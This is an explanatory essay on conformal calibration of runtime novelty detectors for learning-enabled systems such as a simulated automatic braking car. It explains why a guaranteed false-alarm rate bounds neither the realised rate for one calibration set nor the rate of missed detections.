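# Conformal calibration of runtime novelty detectors: what a guaranteed false-alarm rate does and does not establish

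## What a novelty detector does and the two ways it can fail

A runtime novelty detector is software that monitors the inputs of a learned component, such as a car's vision network, and raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the data used to build the component. Conformal calibration is a statistical method that uses a sample of normal data to set the alarm threshold, with a mathematical bound on how often the detector will raise an alarm on normal inputs.

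In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built an automatic braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a learned controller uses that distance and the car's own speed to set the braking force. The car starts about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h and should stop 1 to 3 metres short of the obstacle. CARLA's rain setting runs from 0 to 100, and the network was trained only on images with settings between 0 and 20. On test images its estimates were off by 0.56 metres on average. In one simulated drive, the rain rose past 20, the error grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the one in front. The rain changed only the images, not the car's physics, so a slippery road did not contribute to the crash. The network kept producing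 distances in the usual format, and nothing in the controller's input distinguished good estimates from bad ones.

### What testing and proof leave open

The figure of 0.56 metres was correct for the error in light rain, and more test images from the same settings would only have made the estimate more precise. The designers could have added heavy rain to the training data, but that would not have covered fog, snow or low sun. Cai and Koutsoukos make the general point that training data are necessarily incomplete, so a safety assessment made at design time is incomplete too.

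One advantage of a proof over a test is that it covers every input in a range instead of a sample, but somebody has to specify the range. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the common pattern as assumption and guarantee, meaning that if certain properties hold beforehand, certain others will hold after the system has acted. For neural networks, the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of local robustness, which means that a small, bounded change to an input leaves the network's output unchanged. A proof of local robustness around a set of light-rain images is still true in a downpour, but it doesn't apply to the images taken there. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the assumptions behind such proofs are made at design time, when nobody can anticipate every state of the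 environment.

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions still hold. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) defines it as a lightweight software module that runs in parallel with the controlled system and issues warnings when it detects a violation. Sometimes the check can be exact. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), an offline analysis divides the input space into a region where a proof of safety succeeded and a region where it did not. At runtime, a "shield" leaves the robot's actions alone inside the certified region and replaces any unsafe ones outside it.

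This works because the analysis produces an explicit region. Nobody can write down the set of all camera images that count as light rain, so a novelty detector serves as a statistical substitute for that description. It measures how unusual each new image is compared with a sample of images from the range.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

That measure is the nonconformity score, a single number for each input that is higher for stranger inputs. Of the many possible scores, a simple one is the average distance from the new input to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Cai and Koutsoukos also used the squared reconstruction error of a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, reasoning that such a network reconstructs familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

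An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the reference data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. The detector either flags an input or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution input** (light rain) | False alarm: the car brakes or hands over control for no reason | Correct: the drive continues |
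| **Out-of-distribution input** (heavy rain) | Correct: a fallback can take over | Missed detection: the controller acts on a bad distance |

Some papers call the rate of false alarms the false detection rate or the false positive rate.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) notes that the consequences of false alarms include the work of investigating them, alert fatigue and loss of trust in the system. In the braking case, however, the missed detection is the error that ends in a collision. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. A detector that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero but misses every novel input, so a low false-alarm rate alone cannot show that a detector detects anything.

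Whether a detector has missed a novel input also depends on how the evaluator defines novelty. Cai and Koutsoukos treated every rain setting above 20 as out-of-distribution because 20 was the top of the training range. This convention is sensible, but the network's error need not rise sharply at 21, and the network can also make a large error on an ordinary light-rain image. Safety engineers care about whether the component is wrong, and novelty is a proxy for that.

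### Independence and exchangeability

Any bound on false alarms requires an assumption about how the normal data collected beforehand relates to the normal inputs that arrive in operation. The usual assumption in machine learning is that all of them are independent draws from one distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. Each roll has the same probabilities, and the result of one doesn't help predict the next.

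Conformal methods need only a weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that reordering the data does not change their joint distribution. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains this with lettered tiles. Someone writes each value in the sequence on a tile, puts the tiles in a bag and shakes it. The sequence is exchangeable if, for a person who can see only the bag's contents, every possible original order of the tiles is equally likely.

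Independent draws from one distribution always pass this test, but so do some dependent sequences. When cards are dealt from a well-shuffled pack, every order is equally likely, yet the cards are not independent, because once the ace of spades has appeared it cannot appear again. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general version, sampling without replacement from any finite set. Images pooled from many drives and thoroughly shuffled pass the test for the same reason as the cards.

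The images from a single approach to a stopped car are not exchangeable, because their order matters. At 27 metres per second and 20 images per second, the car covers about 1.3 metres between images, so the true distances begin at roughly 100, 98.7 and 97.3 metres. In reverse order, the images would show a car backing away from the obstacle at motorway speed, which never happens in a braking manoeuvre. Hennhöfer and colleagues name this kind of serial dependence as a standard way for the exchangeability assumption to fail. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that successive inputs to their system are correlated, but argue that if images arrive much faster than the scene changes, the differences between images within a short window are mostly noise and the window can be treated as exchangeable. This is an approximation, and the error it introduces has to be measured.

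If a new normal input is exchangeable with n earlier normal inputs, and a fixed function scores all of them, then the new score is equally likely to land in any position in the sorted list of all n + 1 scores, ignoring ties. The bound on false alarms follows from this.

### From prediction to ships to cars

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version of conformal prediction in 1998. They designed it to attach reliable confidence levels to predictions, not to raise alarms. Instead of a single label, the method outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Shafer and Vovk write that people had previously judged confidence "in a fairly rough way from past experience". Unlike a cut-off chosen that way, a conformal cut-off has a known error rate, which holds for any data distribution and any nonconformity score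 if the data are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Papadopoulos and colleagues (2002) with the variant that needs less computation, which splits the data into one part for fitting and another for calibration.

Conformal prediction came to be used for raising alarms, as well as making predictions, through work on ship surveillance. According to the thesis *Anomaly detection in trajectory data for surveillance applications*, 3,000 to 4,000 commercial vessels are typically present in the Baltic Sea, and only a few analysts watch them. An unexpected stop or a departure from the usual route may be a sign of smuggling, hijacking or an impending collision. Rikard Laxhammar, of the University of Skövde and the Swedish defence company Saab, and Göran Falkman, also of Skövde, applied conformal prediction to this problem in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection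 in streaming vessel data* (2010).

They objected that existing detectors had many parameters to tune, including ad hoc alarm thresholds, which could lead to overfitting and a high alarm rate. A threshold on the distance between two ship tracks, for example, is in units of distance, so an operator has to run the system to find out how many normal ships it will flag. With the conformal anomaly detector, which Laxhammar and Falkman (2012) set out as an algorithm in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, the operator instead chooses the significance level ε, which is the false-alarm probability the operator will tolerate, and the data determine the threshold. A higher ε catches more true anomalies but also flags more normal ships. Only the nonconformity score is left to design, and Laxhammar and Falkman warn that a poor choice may miss subtle but important anomalies.

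The original algorithm was slow because it rescored all the earlier tracks whenever a new one arrived. In *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories*, Laxhammar and Falkman (2015) borrowed the split between fitting and calibration to develop inductive conformal anomaly detection (ICAD). ICAD scores the normal data once, before operation begins, so a calibrated threshold needs little more computation at runtime than a hand-set one. In a test on real vessel tracks, the alarm rate was close to the chosen level. The tracks had no labels marking true anomalies, so the experiment could not count missed detections.

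Nearest-neighbour scores are difficult to use in cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment, because the detector must store its training data and the scores scale badly to camera images. Cai and Koutsoukos replaced them with neural networks that compute the score fast enough to keep up with the camera, which extended the calibrated p-value to image inputs. A later Vanderbilt University dissertation, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, presents several more detectors built on the same framework. Cai and Koutsoukos combine many p-values before raising an alarm, and they still had to set the threshold on the combined quantity themselves, by searching over candidate settings. The ICAD bound does not cover a threshold chosen that way.

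The move from ships to cars also made the exchangeability assumption behind the p-value much harder to defend, though the formula hardly changed. In Laxhammar and Falkman's work, each example is one ship's track, and it is at least plausible to treat the tracks of different ships as exchangeable. They also required a score that can only rise as a track grows longer, so that checking an unfinished track repeatedly cannot push the false-alarm probability for the whole track above ε. In the braking system, each example is one camera image, and the next image is nearly a copy of it.

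### The inductive procedure

ICAD runs as follows.

1. Collect normal data from the conditions the component should handle, and split them at random into a proper training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Fit the nonconformity score on the proper training set only.
3. Score every calibration example and store the n scores.
4. Choose the significance level ε.
5. In operation, score each new input with the same function. Count the calibration scores that are at least as high, add one, and divide by n + 1. The result is the conformal p-value.
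6. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at most ε.

The calibration images should be separate from the training images because a network usually reconstructs images it trained on better than new ones. Calibrating on the training images would make the scores, and therefore the threshold, too low, which would cause more false alarms than ε allows.

Cai and Koutsoukos had 8,160 images in the proper training set and 2,040 in the calibration set. With this calibration set and ε = 0.01, step 6 raises an alarm whenever the new score exceeds the 20th-highest calibration score, so the p-value sets a threshold by rank. (Their formula omits the "plus one", which makes very little difference at this sample size.) The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so ε = 0.01 requires at least 99 calibration examples, and with fewer the detector can never raise an alarm.

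The level ε applies to each input separately. At 20 images per second, a false-alarm probability of 0.01 per image means one false alarm every five seconds on average, which no driver would tolerate. This motivates pooling p-values over time, but correlation between images causes problems for pooling.

An alarm is also ambiguous, because a p-value cannot distinguish between the three possible causes that Cai and Koutsoukos list. The input may be a rare example from the same distribution as the training data, it may be out-of-distribution, or the training examples may not have been independent draws from one distribution.

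### What different kinds of evidence can test

A proof can establish that the false-alarm probability stays at or below ε for every distribution and every score if exchangeability holds, but not whether it holds on a given road. Synthetic data help measure how badly the bound fails when inputs are correlated, because the experimenter sets the strength of the correlation, knows that every input is normal, and can repeat the trial thousands of times. However, real sensor data may be correlated in a different way.

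Measuring missed detections requires actual novelties. In a driving simulator, the experimenter controls conditions such as rain and can count both kinds of error, but can test only the novelties someone thought to include. Experiments on robots involve real sensors and real failures, but usually in small numbers. If a detector raises no false alarms in fifty independent successful runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6% per run, at 95% confidence.

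## The proof that a conformal threshold bounds false alarms

The proof is a counting argument about ranks. In ICAD, one fixed function scores the n calibration inputs and the new input. If the new input is normal and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too.

1. The "plus one" in the p-value's numerator stands for the new score, which is as high as itself. The numerator therefore counts how many of all n + 1 scores are at least as high as the new one. Call this count the rank of the new score. The highest score has rank 1.
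2. The detector raises an alarm when the rank divided by n + 1 is at most ε. Ranks are whole numbers, so this means a rank of k or less, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down.
3. If no two scores are equal, exactly k of the n + 1 scores have rank k or less. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the probability of an alarm is k/(n + 1), which is at most ε.

With 99 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, k is 5. The detector raises an alarm when the new score is among the five highest of 100, which happens for a normal input with probability 5/100. For the braking system's threshold, the 20th-highest of 2,040 calibration scores, the probability is 20/2,041, or 0.98%. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the general result that, for continuous scores, the false-alarm probability lies between k/(n + 1) and ε. These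 limits differ by less than 1/(n + 1), so the bound is nearly exact when n is large.

Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain the same result from the permutation test, an older method. The test compares a quantity computed on the data in their original order with its value under every possible reordering. If the quantity is the rank of the last item, the test's p-value is the conformal p-value.

None of the three steps depends on the distribution of the data or on what the score measures.

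### Ties and small calibration sets

Scores can be equal in practice, for example because software rounds them or caps them at a maximum value. Step 3 then needs a slightly different count. The group of scores with rank k or less has at most k members, because the lowest score in the group has a rank of at most k, and that rank counts every score in the group, since all of them are at least as high. Each of the n + 1 scores has the same chance of being in the group, so the new score's chance is at most k/(n + 1).

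Ties can only make alarms less frequent, but the effect can be large. Suppose 10 of 99 calibration scores sit at the cap. A new input at the cap has rank 11 and a p-value of 0.11, so at ε = 0.05 the detector can never raise an alarm, however strange the input is. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, prove that random tie-breaking makes the false-alarm probability exactly ε. Their rule replaces the rank with a random number between the count of strictly higher scores and the rank. In the example, an input at the cap would then raise an alarm with probability 5/11. The drawback is that the same image might raise an alarm on one occasion and not on another. The details of the randomisation also matter. Deng and Fu show that a similar-looking rule breaks the bound with three calibration scores, producing p-values of 0.75 or less with probability 0.763.

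When ε is below 1/(n + 1), k is zero, so a detector with too small a calibration set never raises an alarm. Random tie-breaking also solves this problem. With 49 calibration examples and ε = 0.01, the detector raises an alarm on a random half of the inputs that outscore the whole calibration set. A normal input does so with probability 1/50, so the false-alarm rate is 0.01. Deng and Fu warn that this doesn't generally substitute for a larger calibration set, because the randomisation adds no information about how often normal inputs score that high.

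### Why the "plus one" matters

Without the correction, the false-alarm probability can exceed ε. Suppose there are 127 calibration examples, ε is 0.01, and the detector raises an alarm when the plain fraction of calibration scores at least as high as the new one is below ε. One score out of 127 is 0.8%, so the detector raises an alarm if at most one calibration score is as high as the new one, which means the new score ranks first or second out of 128. The false-alarm probability is then 2/128, or 1.6%. The corrected p-value is 1/128 for first place and 2/128 for second, so only first place raises an alarm, and the false-alarm probability is 1/128, or 0.8%.

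The plain fraction treats the calibration scores as the whole population of normal inputs, but they are only a sample, and a normal input will sometimes score higher than all of them. The plain fraction is then zero, which is below any ε, so the detector raises a false alarm. With only ten calibration examples, this happens to one normal input in eleven, so a designer who asked for 1% would get 9%. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), which uses the same p-value to look for unusual particle collisions, justifies the correction by saying that it makes the guarantee exact for finite samples and rules out a reported p-value of zero. The correction matters little with the braking system's 2,040 calibration images, where it lowers the false-alarm rate from 21/2,041 to 20/2,041.

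### The rate for one calibration set

The probability in the proof is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee. A designer draws the calibration set only once. The threshold is then fixed, and the detector's false-alarm rate may be above or below ε. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that has paid for one expensive data set and wants to know how its own detector will behave. The marginal guarantee covers the average over many companies with different data sets, which may not reassure this one.

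We can work out exactly how far the realised rate strays from ε if the scores are continuous and the normal inputs are independent draws from one distribution. For each calibration score, some proportion of all normal inputs would score higher. The designer doesn't know these n proportions, but they are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The alarm threshold is the k-th highest calibration score, so the realised false-alarm rate is the k-th smallest of these proportions.

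That rate is at most r whenever at least k of the n numbers are at most r, and the probability of this is binomial. Differentiating that probability with respect to r gives a density proportional to r^(k−1) × (1 − r)^(n−k), which is the density of the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), which agrees with the rank proof, and its variance is mean × (1 − mean)/(n + 2). The table shows the results for ε = 0.05.

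| | n = 99 | n = 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5th-highest calibration score | 50th-highest calibration score |
| Average false-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |
| Range for the middle 95% of calibration sets | 1.7% to 10.0% | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| Chance that the rate exceeds 6% | 28% | 8% |

With 99 examples, about one designer in 40 ends up with more than double the intended false-alarm rate. The relative spread of this rate depends on n times ε, roughly the number of calibration scores above the threshold, so a small ε requires far more data. Bates and colleagues point out that at ε = 0.01, the rate quite possibly exceeds 1.5% even with 1,600 calibration examples.

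Exchangeability alone is not enough for this result. Suppose 100 cards with different numbers are shuffled and the first 99 are used as the calibration set. The cards are exchangeable, so the last one is among the five highest, and raises a false alarm, with probability 5%. But the first 99 cards determine the last one, so the probability of a false alarm given the calibration set is either 0 or 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that, in general, without independence, the distribution of the calibration scores may not approach the true distribution as n grows. Correlated calibration images are a practical example of this problem.

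### Buying confidence with a higher threshold

A calibration-conditional guarantee bounds the false-alarm rate of the specific detector the designer has. It can only hold with a stated confidence, such as 90%, because any calibration set might be unrepresentative by chance.

If ε is fixed in advance, the simplest method is to run the ordinary procedure at a stricter level, as Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest. They choose the level from the Beta distribution so that the realised rate stays under ε with the required confidence. For ε = 0.05 and 90% confidence, with 999 calibration examples, the threshold moves from the 50th-highest score to the 41st-highest, and the average rate falls to 4.1%. With 99 examples, it moves from the 5th-highest score to the 2nd-highest, and the average rate falls to 2%. The method also needs more data. At ε = 0.01, the minimum number of calibration examples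 rises from 99 to 230.

Bates and colleagues make the guarantee hold for every threshold at once, so the designer can choose ε after looking at the results. They replace each possible p-value i/(n + 1) with a larger number bᵢ. They choose these numbers so that, with 90% confidence, the smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is at most b₁, the second smallest is at most b₂, and so on for all n together. By the Beta argument, the false-alarm rate of a threshold at the i-th highest calibration score is the i-th smallest of these random numbers. If all the inequalities hold, a rule that raises an alarm whenever the adjusted p-value is at most t has a false-alarm rate of at most t, for any t.

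With n = 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046. An input that outscores every calibration example therefore can't raise an alarm at ε = 0.004.

Bates and colleagues measured how much the higher threshold reduces detections on standard outlier-detection data sets. They flagged points with a procedure meant to keep the share of normal points among those flagged below 20% on average. On a data set of credit card transactions, the conditional p-values reduced the proportion of outliers found from 68% to 61%. The proportion fell from 42% to under 10% on Digits and stayed at 98% on Shuttle. The Shuttle outliers probably score far above nearly all normal points, so a somewhat higher threshold still catches them, whereas many of the Digits outliers are probably close to the threshold.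 The designer usually can't know in advance which case applies without examples of the novelties.

The ordinary p-values behaved as the theory predicts in these tests. On Digits, the share of normal points among those flagged averaged 20%, which was the target, but in the worst tenth of calibration sets it was about 27% or more. With the conditional p-values, the corresponding figure for the worst tenth was 17%.

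### Alarms per hour and the share that are false

At 20 images a second, ε = 0.01 gives an average of one false alarm every five seconds, or about 720 false-alarm frames among the 72,000 images in an hour. This average holds even if the images are correlated, as long as each one separately satisfies the bound. Correlation affects how the false-alarm frames are grouped, so the driver might see hundreds of isolated flickers or a single alarm lasting 36 seconds. The figure is also an average over calibration sets. With 2,040 independent calibration images, the Beta distribution gives a range of roughly 430 to 1,040 false-alarm frames an hour.

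A rate of one false-alarm frame an hour would require ε = 1/72,000 and at least 71,999 calibration images, which is an hour of footage. The same arithmetic applies at any frame rate, so a designer who wants to promise one false alarm per month needs about a month of normal data. With only this minimum, the threshold would be the single highest calibration score, and there would be about a 13% chance that the realised rate is more than double the target.

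Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) met this limit in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, with a detector for cyberattacks on a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. The detector assesses the plant's sensor readings every 10 seconds. They set the false-alarm probability at 0.001, which they translate into about one false alarm every three hours. Their calibration set, drawn from six days of normal operation, was too small to support a lower probability. They also cite a view from industry that even one false alarm in six months can be too many. Calibrating to that standard would take about 1.6 million normal readings, or six months of undisturbed operation.

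It is also a mistake to read ε as the share of alarms that are false. Suppose one image in 1,000 is novel and the detector catches 90% of the novel ones. In an hour, 72 novel images produce about 65 correct alarms, and the other 71,928 images produce about 719 false ones at ε = 0.01, so 92% of the alarms are false. If one image in ten were novel instead, the same detector would produce 6,480 correct alarms and 648 false ones, and 9% would be false. The share depends on how common novel images are and the fraction of them the detector catches, and the conformal bound includes neither number. For the same reason, a p-value of 0.004 doesn't mean the image has a 0.4% chance of being normal.

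Hennhöfer and colleagues argue that the share of alarms that are false is often the more useful quantity for operators, since it measures wasted investigation. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the most common way to control this share, does so on average with conformal p-values. But the procedure needs a whole batch of inputs before it decides which to flag, and a braking system has to decide on each image as it arrives. Sequential versions exist, though Hennhöfer and colleagues note that they are more conservative. The shared calibration set also makes the p-values depend on one another, which invalidates some other ways of combining them, such as Fisher's test.

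### Claims about the long run

Some researchers have recently described the conformal guarantee as one about long-run error rates. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, applies it to control charts, which factories use to monitor production. The operator plots one conformal p-value per time step and treats any value below α (equivalent to ε here) as a signal. Burger describes this procedure as having a "long-run false alarm rate controlled at α". Hennhöfer and colleagues similarly write that a practitioner should be able to choose an error rate and expect the detector to "respect this level in the long run".

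This doesn't follow for a single chart with a single calibration set. If the normal inputs are independent, the proportion that raise alarms settles over time at the realised rate for that calibration set, and running the chart for longer doesn't bring that rate closer to α. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the realised rate is above 5% for 44% of calibration sets. The claim would be true if the operator collected a fresh calibration set for every input, or if it described the average over many factories. Hennhöfer and colleagues correctly state the formal guarantee as marginal, so the problem is only in their informal wording.

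One of Burger's charts has a further problem. The proof requires a score that treats the calibration readings and the new reading alike, but this chart scores each reading by its distance from the median of the calibration readings alone. With only one calibration reading, the median is that reading, so its score is zero. Practically every new reading then scores higher and raises an alarm on a chart set at α = 0.5. With hundreds of calibration readings the error is presumably small, and fitting the score on separate data removes it.

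*Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) bounds the average number of inputs a chart processes before its first false alarm. The marginal guarantee implies that the probability of any false alarm in the first m inputs is at most m times α, however the p-values depend on one another. Summing the resulting lower bounds on the probability of no alarm in the first 0, 1, 2 and more inputs gives an average run of at least (1 + 1/α)/2 inputs. If each p-value is also valid given everything observed earlier, the bound rises to 1/α. At α = 0.01 these bounds are 50.5 and 100 inputs, or about 2.5 and 5 seconds at 20 images a second.

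Charts that reuse one baseline sample need not meet the condition for the stronger bound. Nguyen and Wang first say that such charts normally qualify, but they concede this point later in a worked example. The chart in that example takes a single baseline reading from a normal distribution and compares every later reading with it, at α = 0.01. Its false-alarm rate is about one in 3,700 if the baseline equals the true mean, and one in 20 if the baseline is two standard deviations off. Nearly one baseline in five gives a rate above the intended 1%.

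In their simulation of this chart, the average time to the first false alarm was about 1,200 readings, much better than either bound. The average is high because lucky baselines produce extremely long runs. Like ε, it is a marginal figure, so it is a poor guide to how the chart will behave in a particular factory.

### Applying the proof to a deployed detector

With this proof, users of a deployed detector do not need to model the distribution of scores or analyse the network that computes them, and anyone can check the calibration by counting. The proof does not establish whether exchangeability holds in operation.

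The bound is an average over all normal conditions. Suppose 90% of normal driving images are dry and 10% show light rain. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% on the dry images and 5.5% on the rainy ones averages out at 1%, so the detector satisfies the bound at ε = 0.01. But at 20 frames per second, a driver who spends an hour in light rain would see about 3,960 false-alarm frames, instead of the 720 expected at a 1% rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues show, for prediction sets, that calibrating each group separately gives a guarantee for each group. The same approach works for alarms, but the designer has to name the groups beforehand and collect enough data for each, which at ε = 0.01 means at least 99 examples of light rain alone. This approach can't be extended to every possible condition. For features that vary continuously, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method with a guarantee at every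 value gives prediction sets no better than trivial ones.

At the water-treatment plant, the false-alarm rate rose when exchangeability failed. Koistinen and colleagues calibrated their detector on data from 2015, and on test data from that year the false-alarm rate matched the chosen 0.001. On normal data from 2017 it was around 0.01, or three to four alarms an hour. They attribute the increase to drift in the plant, since the same few sensors kept causing the alarms. The 2017 data were no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, so the theorem's bound did not apply. Recalibrating with the 2017 data kept the false-alarm rate under control on recordings from 2019, but the detector no longer detected attacks effectively.

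## Why the proof gives no bound on missed detections

Suppose a detector assigns each image a random number between 0 and 1 as its nonconformity score, regardless of the image's content. The calibration scores and the new score are then independent draws from one distribution, so the rank proof applies. With 99 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, a normal image raises an alarm with probability exactly 5/100. An image of heavy rain, or one taken through a mud-covered lens, also gets a random score, so it raises an alarm with the same probability. This detector satisfies the false-alarm bound but misses 95% of novel images on average.

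Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, make the same point about prediction sets. If the scores are random noise, the sets still contain the true label as often as promised, but they are random selections of labels. The guarantee always holds, they write, while the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the score. A designer therefore cannot use the guarantee to tell a good score from a random one.

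A careless evaluation can make the random detector look good. At ε = 0.01 and 20 images per second, it has an 87% chance of raising at least one alarm during ten seconds of heavy rain. An evaluator who counts a drive as detected if any alarm occurred would report a detection rate of 87%, but would get the same rate on ten seconds of dry road.

The rank proof uses only the n + 1 normal scores and makes no assumption about novel inputs. If a novel distribution produces only inputs with scores below the threshold, the detector misses all of them. For example, suppose a detector scores images by reconstruction error, and its network happens to reproduce uniformly grey images almost perfectly. If the camera broke and output only grey frames, those frames would score lower than images of an ordinary road, and the detector would miss the fault at any sensible ε.

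Any detector that accepts inputs outside the normal data misses some novelty, and calibrating on normal data cannot reveal which. Another detector may catch what the first one misses. For example, a simple check on image contrast would catch the grey frames.

Knowing the normal distribution exactly would still give no bound on missed detections. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that for essentially any score computed from the true normal distribution, there are novel distributions that the detector flags no more often than normal data. They construct such a distribution by keeping the distribution of scores the same and changing which inputs produce them. For example, suppose normal inputs are points scattered evenly in all directions around a centre, and the score is the distance from the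 centre. A novel distribution could have the same distances but place every point directly to the right of the centre. Its scores would have the same distribution, so the detector would flag these points with probability ε, even though a plot of a hundred of them would show a line instead of a cloud around the centre.

### Novelty that resembles normal data

Sometimes novel data is so similar to normal data that no score could detect it reliably. Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same inputs.

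The limit on detection follows in one line. Let P be the normal distribution, Q the novel one, and A the set of inputs that raise an alarm. The false-alarm probability is P(A) and the detection probability is Q(A). These differ by at most the total variation distance, so

detection probability ≤ ε + total variation distance.

Averaging over calibration sets preserves the inequality, so it also holds for the marginal guarantee.

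Suppose each input is a single number, normal inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and novel inputs follow the same curve shifted upwards. The best possible detector for this shift flags the highest values. The table shows how often it flags a novel input at ε = 0.01.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Total variation distance | Limit on detection | Best achievable detection |
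|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 39% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 69% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 88% | 75% |

The limit is quite generous at small ε. Even with a shift of two standard deviations, the best detector misses 63% of novel inputs.

These figures are for one input at a time. With 900 independent inputs from the same conditions, the average has a standard deviation of 1/30, so a shift of 0.1 is as easy to detect as a shift of 3 in a single input. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, find the same relationship when testing whether a language model saw some of a benchmark's questions during training. Successive camera images are not independent, so pooling them helps less.

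A large distance between the normal data and each possible novelty still doesn't ensure detection if the designer doesn't know which novelty will occur. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) gives an example in which normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the novelty is spread evenly over either the lower half or the upper half. Each novelty is at distance 0.5 from the normal data. A detector with a false-alarm probability of ε raises alarms on a region of total length at most ε, so the part of that region in at least one half has length ε/2 or less. Novel inputs confined to that half are twice as dense there as normal inputs, so the detector flags them with probability at most ε, which is no better than flagging inputs at random.

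*Power Bounds and Efficiency Loss for Asymptotically Optimal Tests in IV Regression* (2026) explains a theorem, published by Kraft in 1955, that applies when several novelties are possible. The largest gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate that a test can guarantee against all of them is the smallest total variation distance between the distribution of normal data and any mixture of the novelties. If normal data are split into two equally likely halves and the novelty could be either half, an equal mixture of the halves is the distribution of normal data, so the guaranteed gap is zero.

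### Novelty that the score does not register

Other novelties are plainly different from the normal data, but the chosen score doesn't reflect the difference. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used it to detect dogs. Their score measured how far an image's features, the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, lay from those of the training classes. The AUROC, the probability that a random dog scored as stranger than a random normal image, was 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. People can tell dogs from cats, so the information is in the images. But training didn't require the network to learn it, because cats can be separated from trucks and aeroplanes without it.

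The problem also occurs in larger networks. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using scores based on how unsure the classifier was about its label. The detectors missed over 60% of novel images on average when thresholds were set to accept 95% of normal images, equivalent to ε = 0.05. (The paper uses the term "false positives" for these misses because it treats "normal" as the positive answer.) Li and colleagues argue that these scores measure the wrong thing. A photograph of several objects is normal but hard to label, whereas a network can confidently mislabel an object it has never seen.

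They then tested how much of this error a better score could remove. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal and novel images, although a real detector would not have the novel images in advance. Even with features from the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult data set. No score computed from those features could be expected to do much better. The practical scores did worse than the classifier, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most relevant features improved the feature-distance score by over 10 percentage points on average, but which features to keep depended on the novelty, and a selection that helped with one novel data set made detection worse on others.

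A score based on the probability density of the normal data has the same problem, even though it doesn't depend on class labels. In a simple example from Li and colleagues, normal inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and novel inputs follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. At ε = 0.05, a detector that uses the true density flags both tails and catches 52% of the novel inputs. A detector that flags only high values catches 64%, even though its score corresponds to a badly wrong model of the normal data. If the novel inputs were centred at −2 instead, the second detector would miss nearly all of them. The normal data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which detector is better.

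Density also depends on how the designer represents the input. If each value is replaced by its percentile among normal values, the density becomes the same everywhere and cannot rank inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) generalize this argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* and conclude that density-based detection relies on strong assumptions that its users rarely state.

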